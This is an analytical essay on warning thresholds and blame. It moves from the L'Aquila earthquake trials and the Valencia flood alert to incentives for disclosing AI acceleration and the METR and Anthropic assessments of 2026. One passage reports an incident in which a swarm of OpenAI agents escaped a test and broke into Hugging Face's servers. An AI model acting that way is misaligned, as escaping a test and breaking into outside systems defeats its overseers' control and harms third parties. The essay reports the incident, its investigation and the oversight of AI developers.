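On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had shown a clear link between the meeting and what residents did. They said the scientific opinions given there were correct and the scientists could not be held responsible for De Bernardinis's statements. Selvaggi told the court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. Lawyers for the Italian state also asked the court to acquit the scientists, while the prosecutor, Romolo Como, insisted that this was not a trial of science.

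On November 10, 2014, the three appeal judges cleared all six scientists. They found De Bernardinis guilty over only 13 of the 29 deaths and reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. The judges also decided that the March 31 gathering met none of the legal criteria for a meeting of the national Major Risks Commission, the advisory body to which the defendants were said to belong. This weakened the argument that the experts had failed in the commission's duties to the public.

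Crispi notes that the appeal court replaced Billi's social theory with "maxims of experience", generalisations about how people ordinarily behave. The division between 13 deaths and 16 suggests that the court also considered each victim separately. The case is much stronger for a victim who had always gone outside after a tremor, and stopped after hearing De Bernardinis, than for one who had never gone outside.

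Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, rejected every challenge on November 20, 2015. The ruling definitively cleared the six scientists, according to INGV, the national institute for geophysics and volcanology, where Boschi and Selvaggi had worked. *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (Physics Today, 2015) reported that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

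### Claims for compensation

The acquittals led the Civil Protection Department to demand that some of the victims' families return €7.8 million in provisional damages from the first trial. The demand came in 2015, shortly before the sixth anniversary of the earthquake.

Other families had sued the Prime Minister's office, which is responsible for the department, instead of joining the criminal case. A civil court in L'Aquila ordered the office to pay 30 of these plaintiffs a total of €8 million, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. The judge accepted that De Bernardinis's statements could have influenced residents but still considered whether they had influenced the people in this case.

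In July 2024, the L'Aquila appeal court upheld a 2022 ruling against the families of seven students, which found that the Prime Minister's office was not responsible for the students' deaths. The appeal court found no certain evidence that the reassurances had affected what the students did, and described their behaviour as incautious. According to L'Indipendente (2024), the judges saw no proof that any of the experts except De Bernardinis had set out to calm the public. The court ordered the families to pay around €14,000 in legal costs.

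A third case mainly concerned a badly built apartment block in the city centre, where 24 people died. In October 2022, a judge held the builder's heirs 40% responsible and two government ministries 15% each. The judge assigned the remaining 30% to the victims, because they had gone to sleep in the building after two tremors that night, and reduced the compensation accordingly. A victim's mother answered that the authorities had reassured them (VelvetMag, 2022).

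These decisions are hard to reconcile. One court made the state pay compensation because its official had persuaded people to stay indoors, while another reduced families' compensation because their relatives had stayed indoors. The difference may lie in what each family could prove. Few people record why they stayed indoors, so compensation for false reassurance may depend on whether a victim happened to mention a television interview to a survivor.

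### A trial of science or of false reassurance

People who call the case a trial of science can argue that Billi punished experts for how they handled uncertainty, without claiming that he expected a prediction. On this view, the experts had a few hours to answer a question with no certain answer, and most of what they said was correct. A court then found their advice inadequate because a very unlikely event had happened. A fuller assessment would also have concluded that a large earthquake was improbable, so it might not have saved anyone. These critics can add that experts will stop giving advice if they can go to prison for this. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, said that the risk of prosecution would discourage honest opinions, and the American Geophysical Union raised a similar concern.

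The first judgment partly deserves this criticism. Billi gave the same sentence to De Bernardinis, who had told the public there was no danger, and to scientists who had made accurate remarks in a meeting. According to Science in the net, Selvaggi wasn't even a member of the commission and had come with his boss. However, Billi also convicted the experts for lending their authority to a public relations exercise, and scientific uncertainty can't excuse that. The criticism hardly applies to the final outcome, because the higher courts cleared every scientist. But the six scientists spent about two years as convicted criminals and more than five under investigation or on trial, which may be enough to deter other advisers.

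The opposing view is that the courts punished false reassurance. Officials wanted to counter Giuliani's false alarms, decided on a calming message before any expert had spoken, and justified it with a theory that seismologists reject. Residents had a sensible habit of going outside after strong tremors, and some abandoned it because they believed the reassurance. On this view, the crime had nothing to do with the limits of science, since a competent seismologist could have told De Bernardinis in 2009 that he was wrong.

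The rulings of 2014 and 2015 fit this account well, because only De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public there was no danger, remained convicted. But the account oversimplifies the outcome. The courts connected his words to only 13 deaths, and Bertolaso, who had planned the media operation, was not among the seven defendants. De Bernardinis may have sincerely believed what he said. Jordan sees no merit in prosecuting people who were trying in good faith to protect the public, and describes the disaster as the failure of an advisory system under stress.

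An acquittal does not mean that the scientists advised well. Boschi himself called the meeting's risk analysis superficial. Lucy Jones, the seismologist who wrote with Jordan about operational forecasting, thought the appeal court had reached an appropriate result but warned her colleagues not to treat it as a vindication. She said they had to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

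### Why reassurance can be worse than silence

False reassurance can do more harm than silence because it may persuade people to drop a precaution they would have taken on their own judgement. Suppose that 400 of a town's 1,000 households would go outside after a strong tremor. If the authorities say nothing and an earthquake follows, 600 households will be indoors. If a reassuring broadcast has persuaded half of the 400 to stay in, 800 will be indoors.

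Reassurance can also do good, because if no earthquake comes, the same broadcast spares 200 households a cold night in the car. Whether it is justified depends on the warning threshold, the probability above which a given precaution is worth taking. An official who tells people not to bother with a precaution is claiming that the danger is below that threshold, and needs evidence for this just as someone who raises an alarm does. De Bernardinis had no such evidence, because the discharge of energy he relied on does not prevent large earthquakes.

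De Bernardinis's statement would therefore have been just as unfounded if the swarm had died away in April, as most swarms do, but hardly anyone would have noticed. Officials who make such statements about rare dangers are usually lucky, and may come to believe they are good at judging risk.

People with confidential evidence about AI acceleration may face a similar temptation to answer a badly founded alarm with a broad reassurance. Suppose a well-known commentator predicts runaway AI progress by March, and a developer's own data don't support that date. The developer can truthfully say so. But if it says there is no sign of danger, it is making a much broader claim, and outsiders who can't see the data may stop preparing for a danger that the developer has not ruled out.

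### An accurate message for L'Aquila

On March 31, the authorities could have told residents something like this:

> Nobody can predict earthquakes, by measuring radon or in any other way. Most swarms like this one end without a large earthquake, and we think the chance of one in the next week is below 1%. But that chance is much higher than in a normal week, and L'Aquila is in one of the most dangerous earthquake zones in Italy. Small tremors do not make a large one less likely. If you usually go outside after a strong tremor, that is still a sensible precaution. If your building is old or damaged, you may want to sleep somewhere safer until the tremors die down.

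This message would have answered Giuliani without denying the danger, and it would have recommended precautions that made sense at a low probability. Suppose there was a one in 200 chance of a large earthquake that week, and that it would kill one resident in 200. An average resident's chance of dying would then be one in 40,000, which hardly justifies evacuating a city. But for someone in a building so weak that the earthquake would kill half the people inside, the chance would be one in 400, which would easily justify spending a week with relatives.

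The custom of going outside after a strong tremor was a good precaution. The chance that one earthquake will trigger another is highest just after the first and then declines, so people who went out for the night avoided being indoors during the most dangerous hours, with little inconvenience.

The experts would have had trouble giving an official probability, because Italy did not yet have a system for issuing such forecasts. INGV began publishing daily aftershock forecasts on April 7, the day after the disaster. But the authorities could have said, without the 1% figure, that the danger was low but higher than usual. Jordan's commission later recommended publishing probabilities regularly, in quiet times as well as in a crisis, so that people would learn what a small probability means before they had to act on one.

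It is much less clear how many lives a better message would have saved. In *Much to be learned from the L'Aquila tragedy*, McCloskey, a geophysicist, argued that many fewer people would have died if trained scientists had been talking to a public that understood its local hazard. That would have taken years of public education as well as a good statement on March 31. Even the prosecutors blamed the reassurance for only 29 of the 309 deaths, and some of those 29 people might still have gone to bed after hearing "below 1%".

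## Why blame for silence and blame for false alarms are unequal

The cost-loss rule gives the warning threshold that is best for the public, but the person who decides whether to warn also has a job and a reputation to protect. Blame is asymmetric when a false alarm and a miss would harm that person to different degrees. An official will order evacuations readily if voters would forgive a needless one but failing to order a necessary one could mean prison. If the penalties were reversed, the same official would wait for near-certainty, on the same evidence and with the same people at risk.

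### The personal threshold

Let *F* now be the personal cost of a false alarm (earlier, the letter stood for the false alarm rate) and *S* the personal cost of a miss. If the danger has probability *p*, warning costs the warner (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and silence costs *pS*. A warner who cares only about avoiding blame speaks when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*)

The personal threshold is 10% if *F* is 1 and *S* is 9, and 90% if those values are swapped. The formula leaves out how many people the danger might kill and what it would cost to protect them, so the personal threshold matches the public one only by luck or by design.

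| | Personal threshold | If 1% is best for the public | If 20% is best for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***F* = 1, *S* = 9** | 10% | Too quiet between 1% and 10% | Too eager between 10% and 20% |
| ***F* = 9, *S* = 1** | 90% | Too quiet between 1% and 90% | Too quiet between 20% and 90% |

If warners considered only the consequences for themselves, one who would suffer nine times as much for a miss as for a false alarm would wait until a danger was 10% likely. That is too late for a danger that justifies a warning at 1%. Most warners also care about the people at risk, which should pull their threshold towards the public one.

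### Judging decisions by how they turn out

Warners would have less to fear if people judged them on the evidence available at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people do this. In five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions or monetary gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and learned how each turned out. They then rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their willingness to let that person decide for them, and gave better ratings when the outcome was good.

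The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome gave them no further reason to think the choice wise or foolish. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but the outcomes did. With the gambles, the students also judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. A warner whose alarm proves false is in the opposite position, since everyone can see that silence would have done no harm.

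The first of these studies had only 20 participants, who each evaluated 15 medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people recruited online, under a plan registered in advance, and found the same bias. The original study compared each person's ratings of decisions with different outcomes, while the replication compared ratings from different people. The newer design is closer to public life, where people see only one outcome and can't notice that they would have judged the same decision differently after another.

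Hindsight bias, which The Decision Lab's *Why do we judge decisions by results alone?* describes as the feeling after an event that the result was obvious all along, is a separate mistake from outcome bias. Suppose an adviser estimates the chance of a disaster at 5% and says nothing, and the disaster happens. An observer with hindsight bias thinks the adviser should have put the chance at 50% or more. An observer with outcome bias may accept that 5% was a fair estimate and still call the silence a bad decision. A dated record of the estimate would help the adviser answer only the first observer.

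Both biases can increase the blame for either error, making a false alarm look hysterical and a miss look negligent. Which error attracts more blame probably depends on the harm people can see. A missed disaster leaves victims, grieving relatives and often an inquiry, whereas a false alarm may only waste an afternoon for thousands of people. The experiments can't show how large the difference is, because the students were rating short descriptions and their answers didn't affect anyone's career.

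### How politicians avoid blame

Politicians often make the final decision to warn, and Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that they care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. A warning often imposes an immediate loss, such as closed shops or a delayed product. If it works, the gain is a disaster that doesn't happen, and few voters will thank anyone for that. Weaver's account therefore suggests that politicians will be slow to warn before a disaster but will warn too readily just after one, when voters are thinking about the deaths.

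Several of the strategies Weaver lists could delay a warning. A politician can keep a danger off the agenda, pass the decision to somebody else, or find a scapegoat afterwards. Another strategy is jumping on the bandwagon, which for a warner means waiting until others have spoken. Joining others can be useful if someone organises it early enough, because it is much harder for a company to punish a large group than one person. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

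### The late alert in Valencia

Floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia in October 2024. The national weather agency issued its highest-level warning on the morning of the floods, but the regional government didn't send an alert to mobile phones until 8:11 p.m. *This Is What Norwegians Think About Emergency Alerts on Mobile Phones*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes residents as completely unprepared and dependent on social media, local news and word of mouth.

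A needless alert would probably have brought the officials much less criticism. In a Norwegian survey that PRIO commissioned in June 2024, 33% of people said phone alerts made them anxious, but only 6% found them mainly annoying. However, most wanted the loud pop-up alerts kept for the most critical situations, so officials couldn't have sent them for ordinary rain.

Two years after the floods, the criminal investigation was still open. The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, had extended it until April 2027 (Ferrer, 2026, *Mazón, de nou sota els focus per la dana*). Carlos Mazón, the regional president during the floods, has left that office but still sits in the regional parliament, so only the region's high court can investigate him. That court refused to do so on March 16, 2026. *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (El Plural, 2026) reports that prosecutors later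 requested the court's ruling while considering whether he had given false testimony to a committee of the national parliament.

Mazón's legal position is unclear even to his lawyers. *La defensa de Mazón pide a la jueza de la dana* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that they asked the judge in September whether she was investigating him. In late October, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) described him as a kind of "potential" suspect. The judge concluded that his defence incriminates Salomé Pradas, his former interior minister, according to *DANA* (Diari La Veu, 2026).

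The blame for this miss has been severe, but the prospect of blame didn't produce a timely alert. One possible reason is that officials who share a decision can each hope someone else will be blamed. If the penalty for a miss is 9 but each of three officials expects only a one-in-three chance of being blamed, each official's *S* falls to 3. With an *F* of 1, their personal threshold rises from 10% to 25%. However, nobody has established that the Valencian officials were thinking about blame. They may have been slow or badly informed, in which case heavier penalties might not have helped.

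### When speaking is costly even if the warning is right

A weather forecaster who issues a correct tornado warning keeps their job. An AI company's employee who correctly warns the public of AI acceleration might lose theirs, because the evidence was confidential. Let *D* be the personal cost of speaking at all, whether or not the warning proves right. A self-protective holder then speaks when

*p* > (*F* + *D*)/(*F* + *S*)

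If *F* is 1 and *S* is 9, increasing *D* from 0 to 4 raises the threshold from 10% to 50%. If *D* is 9 or more, the holder stays silent even when certain of the danger.

Confidentiality also reduces the expected blame for silence. People can blame an engineer for keeping quiet only if they find out what the engineer knew, and a company that redacts evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, makes that less likely. If the chance of discovery is one in nine, an *S* of 9 becomes an expected blame of 1. The threshold then rises from 10% to 50%, even if speaking carries no penalty beyond the blame for a false alarm.

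OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, first reported on October 1, 2026, gave other employees a reason to revise their estimate of *D*. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

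OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called them a breach of trust. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

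The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers say that she had been using that access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes. They also deny being the source of a press leak about a new model. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

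Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the findings of OpenAI's investigation and how the company treated similar breaches by staff who don't work on safety. Under either account, the three lost their jobs for something other than publicly warning of AI acceleration. But their former colleagues can become more cautious without settling the dispute. An employee who thinks there is even a one-in-four chance that the researchers are right has a new reason to avoid a frank conversation with an outside evaluator. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee may still be unsure which conversations its rules allow, and the researchers asked the company to set this out clearly.

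OpenAI had previously dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. Outside pressure can counter this effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

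An outside evaluator has no job at the company to lose but depends on it for access. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff members and a contractor worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited New York Times reporting that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report.

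An evaluator that publishes an alarming report may worry that the company will allow it less time or data for its next evaluation, or choose a different evaluator. But it also has a strong reason to speak, because it has little to offer except its independence, and a miss it could have prevented might ruin its reputation. An evaluator's *S* may therefore be much larger than an employee's, particularly when the public knows it saw the evidence.

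### Executives' warnings in court

Developers face a different risk, that opponents will use their warnings against them. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop them from developing more advanced AI models. The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

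Swenson (2026) cites two such warnings in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk of SpaceX said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

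A specific warning of AI acceleration could be more useful to a plaintiff than these general remarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofits list recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, among the practices they consider unlawful. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. A developer that announces that its models are speeding up its own research would supply evidence for such cases. Acting on a shared warning may be risky too, since another lawsuit accuses several AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development.

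Silence also carries legal risks. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT, and a developer that hid evidence of dangerous acceleration could face a similar accusation. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by mid-November. If a judge dismisses the nonprofits' case, executives may conclude that they can speak freely, but if it succeeds, their lawyers will probably advise them to say much less about danger, even when it is real.

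### The argument that developers gain from warnings

Some critics think that developers have too little to lose from warnings, because the warnings are good for business. In terms of the formula, the warner receives a reward *R* for speaking, and the threshold becomes

(*F* + *D* − *R*)/(*F* + *S*)

If *F* is 1, *D* is zero and *R* is 1, the threshold is zero, so the developer will issue warnings regardless of its evidence.

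Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, makes a historical case for this view in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and lets the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control what they have built. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about existential risk and praised voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the Act.

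The executives' failure to observe their own moratorium is the strongest part of this case, but it isn't conclusive, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still refuse to stop alone. The order of events also doesn't prove that the warnings caused the weaker rules, since companies lobby against regulation in every industry. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how unusual the AI strategy is, but it may equally suggest that warning people about your own product is normally bad for business. The November lawsuit is an example of how such warnings can hurt a company.

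A claim of AI acceleration is especially hard to interpret because it makes the company behind it look good. A tobacco company that admits its cigarettes cause cancer makes its product look worse, but a developer that says its models now do much of its research is both warning the public and telling investors that it is ahead. Companies probably gain most from broad statements about the distant future, which attract publicity without prompting inspections, whereas detailed evidence of a dangerous trend in their current models might bring inspections, lawsuits and delays.

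### Telling sincere warnings from self-serving ones

The most useful evidence that a developer's warning is sincere is behaviour that would be expensive for a developer that didn't believe it. Suppose an audience thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If 90% of sincere developers and 80% of self-serving ones would sign an open letter, a signature raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 53%. If 40% of sincere developers but only 10% of self-serving ones would pause profitable work, a pause raises it from 50% to 80%.

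Real examples are less clear. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), all the leading AI companies signed a Pacing the Frontier letter, so the signatures do little to distinguish between them. OpenAI went further in August 2026 by pausing some of its work, and Altman said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The pause probably involved some sacrifice, which is some evidence of sincerity. But OpenAI had just had a serious security incident and was already facing Florida's lawsuit, so a company concerned only with its legal position might have done the same. Anthropic did not pause, and argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require a pause. Someone who accepts that argument can't treat Anthropic's decision not to pause as evidence of insincerity.

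It would also help to know whether a developer supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals, and whether it reports reassuring results as readily as alarming ones. A company that reports new dangers mainly when legislators are drafting a bill or investors are deciding whether to buy deserves more suspicion. The most direct evidence would be the company's private plans and safety budgets. If executives predict catastrophe in speeches but plan and budget as though nothing will go wrong, the speeches are probably marketing. Lawsuits that reach the stage of exchanging documents could reveal such plans.

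Even good evidence that a warning was sincere wouldn't show that it was correct. A frightened engineer may have misread a graph, and a company that wants publicity may have measured a real acceleration.

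## What evidence should support a warning of AI acceleration

Anthropic decided in advance what would count as dramatic acceleration. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk, and the current version took effect on July 8. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

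The words "or expect" and "plausibly" both lower the standard of proof. "Or expect" lets a company issue a warning as soon as its forecasts point to a doubling. If it had to observe the doubling first, it would need several models on the new trend, which might take most of a year. "Plausibly" means that AI has to be a reasonable explanation for the doubling, but the company doesn't have to rule out other explanations.

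Suppose Anthropic's researchers think there is a 60% chance that progress has already doubled and, if it has, an 80% chance that AI is the main cause. They would then put the chance of a doubling caused mainly by AI at 48%, which is too low to announce it as a fact. But if they also expect their next few models to bring progress to twice the old rate, they have met the threshold.

A low standard of evidence suits an early warning, but it affects what outsiders should conclude from Anthropic's statements. Anthropic may say it has met the threshold without having observed a doubling, and if it says it has not met the threshold, it is also saying that it doesn't expect one. The first statement may therefore be a weaker claim than people assume, and the second is a stronger one. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, after readers said the policy's wording could be clearer.

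### What Anthropic and METR reported in 2026

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR replied that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

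METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. If METR was right, the February report gave false reassurance even though the danger really was low.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, said that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. One reason was that its best tests had saturated, meaning models now did too well on them for the tests to measure improvement.

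In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version Anthropic gave METR as less sure. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

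METR's criticism is fair. The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would leave nearly a 50% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic had reasons to put the chance lower, perhaps at a third, but someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have thought it was close to zero.

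The August statement also covered only the speed Anthropic thought it had reached, while the policy counts an expected doubling too. In its review of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company voluntarily disclosed a good deal, some of it alarming. METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic had shared both. A developer that showed outsiders nothing would have avoided the criticism.

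METR's larger study appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. Some informed outsiders had expected much less; Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

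On November 10, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical report that accompanies a new model) that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would have thought that no warning was in force.

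### Whether progress has sped up

METR's public evidence on speed comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A model gets a higher score for passing hard tests than easy ones, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR plotted Anthropic's scores over time and estimated that they had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

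METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Release dates would have been misleading if Anthropic had started releasing models sooner after finishing them. For example, if it finished two models a year apart but held the first back for four months and the second for one, their release dates would be nine months apart, and progress would look a third faster than it was.

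Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give quite different answers.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| **METR's main analysis** | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **METR, with other assumptions** | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| **METR, including all developers' models** | 1.4 |
| **dprkay, with a one-off jump at the Mythos model** | 1.63 |
| **dprkay, with the jump and a ten-week delay before the speed-up** | 1.69 |

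The last two rows come from dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who redrew METR's chart with different trend lines.

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption matters because points on the index have no natural size, so nobody can directly check that a rise from 150 to 160 represents as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150. If points are easier to gain near the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

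METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index understated those capabilities, some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction of that error.

The baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's policy calls for comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, but METR used the average over 19 months, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. On dprkay's charts, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, the speed-up over its fastest earlier rate would be only 1.6, well short of an observed doubling.

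A combined trend can also speed up even when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. A chart of the best AI model at each date can bend upwards in the same way when a company that was already improving faster overtakes the leader. METR's main analysis avoids this problem by following a single company.

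Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each one predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. This is very fast, but it would indicate acceleration only if the doubling time were getting shorter, because a constant doubling time corresponds to a straight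 line on the capability index. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is an average doubling time of 4.2 months, so the pace may have quickened a little. However, the team has switched to new and harder tasks, which makes the comparison unreliable.

The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is good, but the evidence for a doubling is weaker. It would be defensible to say that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Saying only that AI progress has doubled would leave out this uncertainty and the fact that the evidence covers one company and one kind of task.

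### Whether AI is the main cause

The most obvious rival explanation is faster growth in the computing power used for training, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR was confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Training runs kept growing, but they had also been growing before October 2025, and steady growth can't explain a change of pace.

Anthropic also introduced a larger class of model with Mythos. A larger model can raise scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and a larger model adds a one-time gain of seven points, scores rise by 22 points that year, and progress appears about one and a half times as fast as usual. Scores from a few later models would show whether the trend had returned to 15 points a year.

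METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone but are consistent with a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, which is how dprkay reads them. On that reading, the remaining speed-up is 1.6 or 1.7, substantial but below Anthropic's threshold.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, raises a different challenge, that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale training in reasoning. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

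For late 2025, this explanation is hard to dismiss, and METR partly agrees, judging that factors other than AI probably played a large role then. METR's claim about AI mainly concerns October 2026. According to Cotra's summary, METR found that AI is probably the main reason progress has *stayed* fast, though Anthropic redacted METR's grounds for this. But OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, so a new training method can apparently sustain a higher pace for some time. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how much of Anthropic's recent gains came from reasoning training, and how much of the work behind those gains AI did.

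Hiring may also have contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was a factor other than AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

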